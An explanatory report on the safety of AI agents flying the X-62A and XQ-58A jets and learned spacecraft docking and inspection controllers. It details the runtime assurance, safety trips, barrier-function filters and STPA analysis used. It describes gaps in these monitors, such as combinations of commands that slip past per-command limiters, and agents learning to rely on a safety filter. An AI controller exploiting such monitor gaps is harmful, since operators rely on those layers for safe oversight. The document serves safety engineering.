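DARPA had planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size jets. *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021), a set of March 2021 slides by the programme's earlier manager, shows commercial drones followed by the L-39 jet trainer and the F-16. That year, Johns Hopkins APL expected subscale aircraft to fly live dogfights within months and AI-flown L-39s to face real opponents in late 2023 and 2024.

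Testing an unproven agent on a small aircraft limits the damage from a crash, but small aircraft don't fly like an F-16. The upgraded X-62A performed like an F-16 and could already survive a bad controller. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron said that going directly to the full-size aircraft saved a year or more.

ACE used another jet trainer, the L-29, to study trust. A test pilot sat in the back with sensors recording physical responses, while another pilot in the aircraft played the part of the AI, so the primary controller was a human.

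### What the agents controlled

Three companies, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, supplied agents for the X-62A, and APL supplied one that served as a benchmark. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems in 2021. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that a team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined in 2022 and flew a newer type of neural network live within six months.

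The teams tested their agents in simulation and then with the aircraft's hardware before flying them. In flight, control worked as follows:

1. The agent receives data on its own aircraft and the opponent. Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains that the opponent's data did not come from the X-62A's sensors. They might amount to fewer than 100 numbers.
2. The agent commands the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would.
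3. APL's software, the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), connects the agent to the aircraft's systems.
4. Conventional flight control software turns the commands into movements of the control surfaces.
5. The safety trips can disengage the agent and hand the aircraft to the safety pilot.

The conventional software in step 4 is necessary because the F-16's airframe is unstable without it. Search considered an agent unlikely to succeed if it moved the control surfaces directly.

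The trips do not check the rules of air combat training. Johns Hopkins APL says its engineers put training rules and safety protocols into the software and set up communication links so the pilots and the ground team could follow what was happening. APL does not describe ADOM disengaging an agent that broke a rule.

### Twelve flights in December 2022

The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that AI agents flew the X-62A 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022 for two programmes. ACE's agents practised dogfighting against simulated AI opponents. The laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), tested agents in one-on-one combat beyond visual range, also against a simulated opponent. The agents had to stay within real airspace boundaries, but they could not collide with an opponent because the opponents were simulated.

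Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that the AI flew for more than 17 hours. One sentence in the release describes this as a single flight, but The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* treats it as the total for both programmes. The total is much more plausible for a fighter, since it averages about 1.4 hours per flight over 12 flights.

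Engineers could switch the aircraft between the two programmes' agents in minutes, and several times pilots completed tests for both within hours. An AACO official attributed this to the design of the safety trips. The team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly it again within hours, without raising new airworthiness or safety issues.

### Changing the software overnight

ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The line count doesn't measure how much the agents changed, because retraining a network alters its weights and may not change any code.

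FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported that engineers retrained the AI daily and updated flight control laws overnight for the next morning's flight. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that the team could also upload software while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air.

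As in VISTA's earlier experiments, engineers did not have to fully verify each change before flying it, because the aircraft's protection did not depend on the experimental software. Gray, the school's chief test pilot, still rated every flight "low risk".

Accounts differ on whether the 21 flights include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the aircraft completed 21 missions before the dogfights began. But the Defense Department's written update, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), places the 21 flights "between December 2022 and September 2023", and Defense One gives the same period. The dogfights took place that September, so the official total almost certainly includes them. The two programmes together made only 12 flights in December 2022, so at least nine of the 21 must have been in 2023. The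 announcements don't specify how many of the flights involved a crewed opponent.

### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

The September dogfights took place over a couple of weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The agent flew the X-62A with safety pilots aboard, and a human pilot flew an ordinary F-16 against it.

The team started with defensive manoeuvres, in which the agent tried to escape an attacker, then let the agent attack, and finally flew the two aircraft nose to nose. This order left the manoeuvres in which distance is harder to control until later. When the agent is defending, the human behind it can see it and break off, but an attacking agent decides how quickly to close in. In a nose-to-nose pass, both aircraft have very little time to react.

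The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 mph. That is probably their closing speed, since two jets flying head-on at 600 mph each would approach each other at 1,200 mph. At that rate, they would close a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the speed as Mach 2, which is faster than 1,200 mph at any altitude where these aircraft fly.

### Altitude and separation rules

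Shield AI says a fight would be stopped, which pilots call a "knock-it-off", if an aircraft flew below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. Both limits were much stricter than in the 2020 simulation, which allowed flight down to 1,000 feet and gave the highest damage rate at a distance of 500 feet.

Suppose an agent crosses the 10,000-foot minimum in a vertical dive at 550 mph (246 m/s), and the safety pilot takes two seconds to start a 5 g pull-up. The aircraft loses about 490 m during the delay and, by the formula for a pull-up, another 1,540 m during the maneuver, for a total of about 6,700 feet. The ground at Edwards is roughly 2,300 feet above sea level. Even if the minimum altitude is measured from sea level, the jet still has about 1,000 feet to spare, whereas it would hit the ground with the simulation's minimum.

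The separation rule leaves much less time. Two jets flying directly at each other, each at 600 mph, close the last 1,000 feet between them in less than 0.6 seconds. If only one turns, it takes about 3.6 seconds to move 1,000 feet to the side in a level 5 g turn. It has to start turning when the jets are about 6,200 feet apart, or earlier if it has to roll first.

A knock-it-off call at 1,000 feet would come too late to prevent a head-on collision, so the agent has to aim to pass beside the other aircraft, and the pilots have to recognise a bad approach well before the aircraft reach that limit. According to the Defense Department's update, the team had trained and tested the agents for collision avoidance, and the requirements also included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire.

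### Takeovers, safety trips and broken rules

Three different events could indicate a problem with an agent. The published record treats them differently:

| Event | What happens | What officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot takeover | The safety pilot disengages the agent | None needed in the dogfights |
| Safety trip | The aircraft disengages the agent automatically | No count published |
| Broken training rule | The agent violates a rule, such as minimum separation | None in the test campaign |

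Kohler reports that the pilots never had to activate the safety switch during the dogfights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Hefron said the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the dogfights or the earlier flights.

These statements do not rule out safety trips, which leave the safety pilot flying the aircraft without the pilot having to press the switch. For example, if an agent pulled too hard in a turn, the aircraft might disengage it before the pilot decided to act. Neither the official announcements nor the press coverage gives a count of trips for the ACE flights.

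Valpiani said in a DARPA video, quoted by The Debrief, that there were "no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. His statement is direct evidence of what happened, but it comes from the organisation that ran the tests and has no accompanying flight data. Shield AI describes the aim less strictly, as "near-zero safety violations".

An agent could break a rule without causing a safety trip, for example by passing 900 feet from the other F-16 in a smooth, gentle turn, with its speed and load well inside the aircraft's limits. It could also cause a trip without breaking a rule, by pulling too hard while no other aircraft is nearby.

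### What changed between simulation and flight

Hefron said the December 2022 flights revealed some differences from simulation but no major problems. He didn't specify the differences. Valpiani later said that some of the agents' behaviour had been unexpected.

Shield AI reported that in early flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, which made engagements difficult. They recommended limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added this constraint to the agent's training, and the company reported immediate improvements in precision and safety at the next tests.

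If the gun range is 3,000 feet, as in the 2020 rules, an agent closing at 200 knots has about 6 seconds to aim before it reaches the 1,000-foot separation limit, compared with about 24 seconds at 50 knots. The 2020 scoring would have encouraged an agent to get closer, but Shield AI does not explain why its agent approached so fast.

The pilots corrected the agent rather than the safety system. A fast approach that kept the aircraft within its flight limits would not trigger the safety trips. Recognizing this kind of fault takes someone who knows what a good attack looks like, and the X-62A let test pilots watch from the cockpit while the agent flew. Hefron told Aerospace America that the experience "wasn't terribly different" from flying with a student, because an instructor doesn't always know what the student is thinking either.

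### Undisclosed win rates

Officials refused to publish how often the agents beat the human pilots, citing national security. They said only that the agents had performed well and that the tests were mainly about safety.

In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat, "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He attributed the wins to the AI's faster reactions, but didn't distinguish live dogfights from simulated ones. Shield AI's figures of more than 90% kills when attacking and fewer than 10% deaths when defending were targets its agents had to meet before live flight, not results from the X-62A.

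A win rate would also be hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. The agents received the opponent's data directly, whereas in a real fight they would have to find and track an enemy who was trying to hide. The weapons were simulated, and some fights were set up to start with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

### Kendall's flight in May 2024

The tests continued in 2024, and on 2 May Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A. The U.S. Air Force reported that neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls during the test flight. An Associated Press reporter witnessed the event, and the Los Angeles Times published the account as *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024). The aircraft exceeded 550 mph and pulled 5 g in an hour-long flight against a crewed F-16. The Air Force calls the opponent a "simulated threat", which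 probably means the F-16 played the enemy.

The reporter wrote that the jets flew within 1,000 feet of each other. If exact, that distance would break the separation rule Shield AI describes, but the figure may be rounded, and neither account mentions a violation or a knock-it-off call. By then the X-62A had made about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight in September. The reporter also wrote that some AI versions under test were already beating human pilots, but gave no scores or conditions.

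After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but that humans would always oversee their use. The flight was evidence that an agent could manoeuvre safely with a passenger aboard and a safety pilot ready to take over. It didn't test whether the agent could identify a real target or decide when to fire. ACE started the programme that later put DARPA's AI agents in the F-16s at Eglin.

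## Learned spacecraft inspection and docking, from 2021

Since 2021, researchers working with the Air Force Research Laboratory have trained agents to inspect and dock with other spacecraft, and have paired those agents with runtime assurance. The work has taken place in simulation and in laboratories. Unlike the X-62A, which carried a safety pilot when its agents flew, a small satellite approaching another has nobody on board to take over, and its operators may be in radio contact for only minutes at a time.

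Runtime assurance suits flight close to another spacecraft because there is no wind and a few equations predict the relative motion well, so a monitor can calculate where a command will lead. A collision can destroy both craft. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* that in 2005 DART, a spacecraft running conventional pre-programmed software, accidentally hit the satellite it was approaching. Operators have traditionally planned close manoeuvres far in advance, and they cannot watch every one as the number of satellites grows.

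### How two satellites move around each other

Two satellites in nearly the same orbit drift relative to each other even with their engines off. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations describe this drift as seen from one of them, the target. For the other craft, the chaser, they are

x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′ + Fx/m

y″ = −2nx′ + Fy/m

z″ = −n²z + Fz/m

Here x is the chaser's distance from the target in the direction away from the Earth, y is its distance ahead along the orbit, and z is its distance out of the orbital plane. One prime means speed and two mean acceleration. F is thrust, m is the chaser's mass, and n is the angle in radians that the target moves through each second on its orbit.

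A chaser above the target accelerates upwards, and one below it accelerates downwards. Moving up or down also pushes the chaser backwards or forwards, and moving forwards or backwards pushes it up or down. Out of the orbital plane, it swings back and forth like a pendulum. The equations assume that the target's orbit is circular and that the two craft are close together compared with their distance from the Earth.

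The docking studies use n = 0.001027 rad/s, which gives a 102-minute orbit. Their 12 kg chaser has up to 1 N of thrust along each axis, enough to accelerate it at 0.083 m/s². At 100 m above the target, the natural upward acceleration is 0.0003 m/s², which the thrusters can easily overcome.

The equations also show that a chaser moving at the right speed can circle the target on an ellipse without using fuel. An ellipse that reaches 100 m above and below the target also reaches 200 m ahead of and behind it, and the chaser's speed at the top is 2n × 100, or 0.21 m/s. A backup controller can steer the chaser onto such an ellipse and leave it there.

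### A speed limit that depends on distance

The docking studies require the chaser to slow down as it gets closer. In Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, the rule is

speed ≤ 0.2 m/s + 2n × distance

At 100 m the limit is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 100, or about 0.41 m/s. Other studies multiply the distance by 4n or 7.5n:

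| Distance | Limit with 2n | Limit with 4n | Limit with 7.5n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| 50 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.41 m/s | 0.59 m/s |
| 100 m | 0.41 m/s | 0.61 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

These speeds are far lower than braking requires, since the thrusters can stop the chaser from 0.41 m/s in about five seconds and one metre. The margin is there for faults. If the thrusters fail when the chaser is 100 m away and on a collision course, the operators have about four minutes to react.

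An agent could obey the rule and still be counted as crashing. The rule permits the chaser to move at 0.24 m/s when it is 20 m from the target, but Hamilton and colleagues counted any speed above 0.2 m/s within 20 m as a crash.

### Finding the nearest safe thrust

A safety filter can enforce this rule with a control barrier function, a formula for the margin that remains before the vehicle breaks a limit. For the speed rule the margin is

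h = 0.2 + 2n × distance − speed

It is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −k h

where k is a positive number chosen by the engineers. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. At zero it may not shrink at all, and if it is already negative it has to grow. At every step the filter does the following:

1. It receives the thrust that the agent requests.
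2. For each limit, it works out which thrusts satisfy the condition.
3. Among the thrusts that satisfy all the conditions, it finds the one with the smallest squared difference from the request.
4. It sends that thrust to the thrusters. If the request was already safe, this is the request itself.

Because each condition is linear in the thrust, a standard method called quadratic programming solves step 3 quickly.

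Suppose the chaser is 100 m ahead of the target on its orbit, flying straight at it, and the agent requests the full 1 N towards the target. With acceleration a towards the target, the margin changes at a rate of −2n × speed − a. The condition therefore becomes

a ≤ k h − 2n × speed

With k = 0.1 per second, the filter responds like this:

| Speed towards the target | Margin h | Thrust after filtering |
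|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m/s | 0.205 m/s | 0.24 N forwards |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.105 m/s | 0.12 N forwards |
| 0.39 m/s | 0.015 m/s | 0.01 N forwards |
| 0.405 m/s | 0 | 0.01 N braking |
| 0.45 m/s | −0.045 m/s | 0.06 N braking |

If the agent also requests sideways thrust, the filter does not change that thrust, because at this moment it does not affect the speed or the distance. A switching design would allow the full 1 N at 0.30 m/s and take over about 1.3 seconds later, when the chaser reached the limit. Engineers later tried barrier functions on a fighter too.

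### Four designs for the same docking

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, applied four designs to a simulated docking. The designs differ in how they identify a safe state and how they intervene:

| | Safe states from a formula (explicit) | Safe states from simulating the backup (implicit) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Predicts the next state and switches to the backup if the formula rules that state out | Switches if the backup could no longer keep the chaser within its limits |
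| Filter | Adjusts the thrust using barrier functions, and needs no backup controller | Adjusts the thrust so that the whole backup path stays within the limits |

Explicit designs need less computation during flight, but someone has to find a formula beforehand and prove that the thrusters can always enforce it. Implicit designs avoid that work but have to simulate a path at every step, which takes longer if they simulate more points or look further ahead.

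For the speed rule, Dunlap and colleagues proved that strong enough thrusters can always keep the chaser within the limit, so the safe set is the same as the constraint set. However, their condition compares the thrust limit with an acceleration and leaves out the chaser's mass. Including the 12 kg mass reduces the distance to which the condition holds from the stated 10 km to about 2.9 km, which is still much farther than the last few hundred metres of a docking.

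They also proposed several stages of intervention. A filter or an unlatched switch corrects the primary controller in normal operation. If that fails, or an operator wants to pause and investigate, a latched backup takes over and can hold the chaser on a parking ellipse. The last resort is the "safe mode" that satellites already have, in which the craft turns its solar panels to the Sun.

### Training with the safety system on

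A safety system can also run while an agent is still learning. The agent then doesn't waste training time on crashes, and it could train on real hardware. But an agent that never experiences the result of a bad command may learn to rely on the system to stay safe.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out how often this happens. They ran an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a system at a time to see what that part contributes. They varied the type of safety system, whether the agent lost reward when the system intervened, and the learning algorithm. They trained ten agents in each configuration, each from a different random seed, and tested each trained agent 100 times. Some tasks involved balancing a pendulum. In the docking tasks, the chaser started at rest, 100 to 150 m from the target.

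These are results for agents trained with a switching system and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Docking task | Switching system | Penalty for interventions | Docked with the system on | Docked with it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | Explicit | No | 85% | 83% |
| Two dimensions | Explicit | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| Two dimensions | Implicit | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Implicit | Yes | 73% | 46% |
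| Three dimensions | Implicit | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Implicit | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents sometimes came to depend on the system. In the clearest case, the third row, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the researchers switched the system off. Within a configuration, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed. The penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out, as the fourth row shows.

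Agents can also depend on the safety system without this showing in their success rate. In the first row the success rate barely changed, but without the safety system those agents broke a limit in an average of 155 out of 230 time steps. They had learned to reach the target but relied on the safety system to keep them within the speed limit. With the penalty, agents averaged about one violation per run.

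Another method recorded the system's corrected command as if the agent had chosen it. In the two-dimensional task with explicit switching, PPO agents trained this way never docked. Hamilton and colleagues think the constant corrections near the limits kept the agents from exploring enough.

The most reliable method used no safety system during training and took away reward when the agent broke a limit. If training must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a safety system with a penalty, preferably with explicit switching. Most of the evidence for docking comes from agents trained with PPO. Those trained with the other algorithm, SAC, docked in at most 6% of the two-dimensional tests with explicit switching, partly because the designers chose the rewards for PPO.

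### Inspecting a satellite under thirteen limits

An inspection needs more safety rules than a docking because the chaser spends a long time near the target and has to protect its camera, keep its battery charged and control its temperature. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) simulated a chaser that controls both its position and its orientation. The agent had to see almost all of 100 weighted points on a 10 m-radius sphere, and a point counted only if it was sunlit.

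A filter with barrier functions enforced thirteen limits at once. The team trained ten agents with the filter and ten without it, then gave each agent the same 100 test cases. The table shows the average percentage of time in violation:

| Limit | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 m between centres | 0.14% | 0 |
| Speed below 0.2 m/s + 7.5n × distance | 4.24% | 0.001% |
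| Within 800 m of the target | 0.003% | 0 |
| No collision within 500 s if the thrusters fail | 0.99% | 0 |
| At most 5 m/s along each of three axes | 0 | 0.06–0.08% per axis |
| Camera at least 40 degrees from the Sun | 0.50% | 0 |
| One side of the craft no hotter than 10°C | 0 | 0.007% |
| At least 1 kJ in the battery | 0 | 0 |
| At most 2 degrees per second around each of three axes | 0 | 0 |
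| Any of the above | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The remaining violations occurred because limits conflicted. For example, a hot chaser might need to turn away from the Sun faster than the rotation limit allows. No combination of thrust and torque would then satisfy every condition, so the optimisation would have no solution. The team therefore allowed the filter to break any limit except the minimum separation, but penalised violations very heavily in the optimisation.

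Most of these violations involved the 5 m/s limit. A chaser can exceed 5 m/s without breaking the distance-dependent rule only if it is more than about 620 m from the target. Almost all of those violations must therefore have happened far from the target, where they posed little immediate danger of a collision.

The filter needs the equations of motion to enforce the thruster-failure limit, because a chaser without thrust follows a curved path relative to the target. If the thrusters fail when the chaser is 100 m ahead of the target and heading straight at it at 0.41 m/s, the chaser will curve away and pass about 24 m from the target's centre. A chaser that seems to be heading clear of the target may curve into it. The filter checks 500 seconds ahead, about a twelfth of an orbit, so it does not rule out a later collision. During training, the agent also lost reward if it finished an inspection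 on a path that would hit the target within two days.

The agent chose a command every 10 seconds, and the filter corrected it every second. At full thrust along one axis, the chaser's speed can change by 0.83 m/s in 10 seconds, enough to far exceed a limit between checks.

Both groups of agents completed the inspection. Those with the filter typically took 3,264 seconds, compared with 3,031 for those without it. Their thrusters produced a total speed change of 15.9 m/s, compared with 10.9 m/s, so they used nearly 50% more fuel. The team tested each agent only in the setup it had trained in, so the results don't show whether the agents trained with the filter depended on it.

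*Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) also simulated a limit on total fuel. Such a limit does not fit the barrier-function method, so a separate switching system enforced it.

### Fast enough for a space processor

Processors for spacecraft have to withstand radiation and are often years behind those on the ground. A filter that finishes its calculation too late gives no protection. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, estimated that the inspection task needs at most ten commands a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. They timed a neural network and a filter running together on two commercial processors and a radiation-tolerant one:

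| Filter | Commercial, typical | Commercial, slowest | Radiation-tolerant, typical | Radiation-tolerant, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 2.4–4.6 ms | 15 ms | 0.14–0.15 ms | 2 ms |
| Implicit, path in 10 s steps | 3.3–6.1 ms | 21 ms | 0.5–0.6 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Implicit, path in 1 s steps | 13–20 ms | 45 ms | 5.2–5.6 ms | 10 ms |
| Discrete-time | 9–15 ms | 1,925 ms | 3.7–13 ms | 60,000 ms |

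The discrete-time filter predicts the state at the next step, so it can run less often. But this makes the optimisation nonlinear and harder to solve. The typical solving time was acceptable, but a control system has to meet its deadline every time, and in some cases the program reached the team's 60-second limit without finishing.

The other filters met the 100-millisecond deadline in these tests. The team also tested filters alone, with random commands and some starting states that might already have been unsafe. In those tests, an explicit filter once took 148 ms on a third commercial processor, and an implicit one took up to 543 ms on another. The programme's summary, that most configurations never took more than 2 ms, is therefore too favourable. The team ran C++ on the radiation-tolerant processor and Python on the commercial ones, so the times are not a fair comparison of the hardware.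 They did not test a radiation-hardened processor, the slowest and most durable type.

### Quadrotors as stand-ins for spacecraft

The laboratory also flew small quadrotors along the paths that spacecraft would take. A computer simulated the orbital motion, scaled it down, and commanded a quadrotor to follow it inside a cage while cameras measured its position. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reported nine runs. The agent and filter received only simulated positions in six runs and the noisy measured positions in the other three.

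The filter had six barrier functions, including the speed rule with 2n. To test it, the team replaced the neural network with a conventional controller that steered straight at the target. When the filter used simulated positions, it held the simulated chaser 10 m from the target, but the quadrotor strayed inside the limit because the filter had no information about its actual position and could not correct the error. When the filter used measured positions, both the simulated chaser and the quadrotor crossed the limit. The chaser then settled at around 10 m instead of continuing to the target, because the barrier condition pushes a negative margin back towards zero. At this scale, a 1 m error in space was only 1.5 cm in the laboratory. Dunlap and colleagues suggested using barrier functions that allow for disturbances.

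In another run with simulated positions, the filter supervised a network trained without safety rules. The filter intervened often to enforce the speed limits, and the chaser orbited slightly closer to the target. The chaser missed some of the inspection points but used less fuel than when the same network ran without the filter.

Only one run combined a neural network, the spacecraft safety filter and measured positions. Noise pushed the chaser off its expected path and towards the wall of the cage, and a second safety filter, which kept the quadrotors away from the walls and each other, had to intervene. The same thing had happened when the network ran without the spacecraft filter. The wall was part of the laboratory, and a larger scale factor would have kept the path away from it. The runs tested how the software handles noisy measurements, but the orbital motion was calculated and no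 thruster fired.

### What has flown in orbit

These studies were part of, or led up to, the Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) program, a three-year Air Force Research Laboratory effort. Its January 2025 report describes agents, safety filters and an operator's display working together in the quadrotor laboratory. The operator can choose among agents, rank the safety limits, change their values or switch them off. Switching off a limit could be risky if the agent has learned to rely on it. Hobbs and colleagues left it to future work to test the display with spacecraft operators.

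The programme's researchers also tried to prove how a network itself would behave. With researchers at Stanford, they proved that a small network for two-dimensional docking would always dock the spacecraft from anywhere in a bounded region, without ever going too fast. Hobbs and colleagues noted that such proofs also require fairly simple motion.

STARS reported no flight in orbit, and no one appears to have published an orbital inspection or docking by a learned controller under runtime assurance by late 2026. However, a learned controller with a safety layer around it has turned a satellite in orbit. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) described tests on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German satellite launched in January 2025. The network, trained entirely in simulation, rotated the satellite by changing the speeds of three reaction wheels. It successfully repeated its pointing manoeuvres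 in orbit.

A separate module called the Safety Cage compared the satellite's telemetry with fixed limits. If a reading fell outside those limits, a safety trip would immediately switch off the network and put the satellite into a safe idle state. The rules also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

Idling is a good backup for a satellite that is only turning and has nothing nearby to hit. A chaser spacecraft 100 m from its target could drift into the target within minutes of idling, so its backup controller has to put it on a safe path before it idles.

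## Layered safety for jets with no pilot aboard, from 2023

On 25 July 2023, AI agents flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for three hours on an Eglin Air Force Base range in Florida. They came from the Air Force Research Laboratory team whose earlier agents had flown the X-62A with a safety pilot aboard. The XQ-58A had nobody aboard to take the controls, so safety depended on the aircraft, the software and people elsewhere.

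The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* reports that the flight followed millions of hours of simulation, sorties on the X-62A, and ground tests with the XQ-58A's hardware. During the flight, an agent solved a tactical "challenge problem". The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie solves air combat challenge problem while under AI control* reports that the jet flew over the Gulf of Mexico with a crewed F-15E alongside.

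### Three groups of protections

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* describes how the test team prepared. Bowers, who worked for the flight test squadron at Eglin, wrote it with Thomas, who worked for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The primary controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It received the aircraft's state, the safety limits and data on other aircraft, and commanded load factor (how many g to pull), roll rate and throttle. The jet's own flight computer turned these commands into control movements.

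| Group | Protection | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Command limiters | Clip each command to a minimum and maximum |
| Aircraft | Safety trips | Disable the agent if the jet exceeds a speed or altitude limit |
| Agent | Training | Teaches the agent in simulation to stay within the limits |
| Agent | Its own safety trips | Make the agent disable itself if the jet exceeds a limit |
| Test team | Manual disabling | Lets the remote pilot disable the agent at any time |
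| Test team | Abort limits | Tell the team when it must disable the agent |
| Test team | Briefings | Prepare the team for unsafe things the agent might do |

A test conductor directed the flight and could order an abort. An autonomy operator loaded the agent's tasks, and a chase pilot in a crewed aircraft reported weather and traffic by radio. The backup controller was a short scripted transition manoeuvre followed by the remote pilot on the ground. When the agent disengaged, the manoeuvre levelled the wings and nose, steadied the speed and gave control to the remote pilot.

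### One dive through the layers

Suppose an agent chasing another aircraft banks to 120 degrees and lets the nose drop 30 degrees below the horizon at 200 m/s. The jet then descends at 100 m/s, or about 330 feet per second. Under limits invented for this example, the team must abort below 12,000 feet, the agent disables itself at 11,000 and the aircraft disables the agent at 10,000.

1. In training, dives towards the minimum altitude cost the agent reward, so it should roll level and pull up. Assume that the real jet responds differently from the simulated one, and the agent pulls before it has rolled level.
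2. The command limiters cut its request from 8 g to 4 g. This protects the wings, but the dive continues.
3. At 12,000 feet the team has to abort. The jet reaches the next limit three seconds later, so if noticing the problem, calling the abort and pressing the switch take four seconds, the team is too late.
4. At 11,000 feet the agent should disable itself. Assume that its software has a fault and it doesn't.
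5. At 10,000 feet the aircraft's safety trip disables it.
6. The transition manoeuvre takes two seconds to roll the wings level, which costs 200 m, and a 3 g pull-up costs another 273 m. The jet levels off at about 8,450 feet, and the remote pilot takes over.

The automatic trips act faster than the remote pilot, who has very little time to respond in a steep dive. But they measure only a few quantities, and the pilot can recognise trouble that no numerical limit describes.

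### How STPA looks for accidents

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how accidents can happen even when no component breaks. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then diagram the controllers, which are the people and systems that give commands, and the feedback each one receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out why a controller might make these mistakes with the information it has.

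Bowers and Thomas illustrate the method with an uncrewed aircraft that is low on fuel and has to land. Its software has no measurement of the wind on the ground, but it measures a large sideslip at altitude, infers a strong crosswind at the landing site, and aborts. The remote operator could force a landing, but has heard that the crosswind is acceptable and expects the aircraft to land by itself. If the operator requests another landing instead of forcing one, the software aborts again while the fuel runs down. The aircraft can be lost this way even though the software follows its rules and the operator acts sensibly.

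For the XQ-58A, the team held sessions of four, five and two days, partly to learn the method. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections could handle it. According to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the analysis came after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight test. It therefore exposed gaps that those reviews had missed.

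### Commands that are safe one at a time

The command limiters checked each command separately. They could not stop the agent from combining two permitted commands dangerously.

For example, a 4 g pull with the wings level makes a jet climb. If the agent first rolls the jet upside down, the same pull sends it towards the ground. At a constant speed v and a load of n times gravity, the height it loses before it is level again is

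height lost = (v² / g) × ln((n + 1) / (n − 1))

At 200 m/s and 4 g, that is about 2,080 m, or 6,800 feet, without a single command outside its limits.

The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so they could not detect a growing oscillation. Suppose the roll-rate limit is 60 degrees per second and the agent rolls alternately left and right, starting at 5 degrees per second and increasing the rate by half each time. Its first seven commands are roughly 5, 7.5, 11, 17, 25, 38 and 57 degrees per second. The limiter first intervenes on the eighth, when the jet is already rocking violently, and it only caps the oscillation instead of stopping it.

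Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres instead of only clipping commands. The team created new mitigations for the unsafe combinations, but the abstract doesn't describe them.

### A cut-off that was hard to test

The team could not easily change the speed and altitude limits in the aircraft's automatic cut-off. The cut-off therefore could not enforce the smaller envelope cleared for the test, so the aircraft needed another protection mechanism. The team could also test the cut-off in flight only by approaching the real limits, which the cut-off was meant to prevent.

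With adjustable limits, a team can set an artificial floor at 20,000 feet, let the agent dive through it and still have plenty of height left if the cut-off fails. The Air Force had already tried this approach with TACE, a safety layer from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that sits between an aircraft's mission software and its flight controls. Casem's *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* described a 2019 test on a 12-foot jet capable of about 250 knots. The team planned to let the jet fly itself past boundaries set before take-off, so that TACE would take over and steer it to a safe point. TACE also flew at Eglin in July 2023, the same month as the XQ-58A test, on a small drone that made five flights totalling 2.7 hours, according to Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*.

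### Who is flying?

The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. The pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions.

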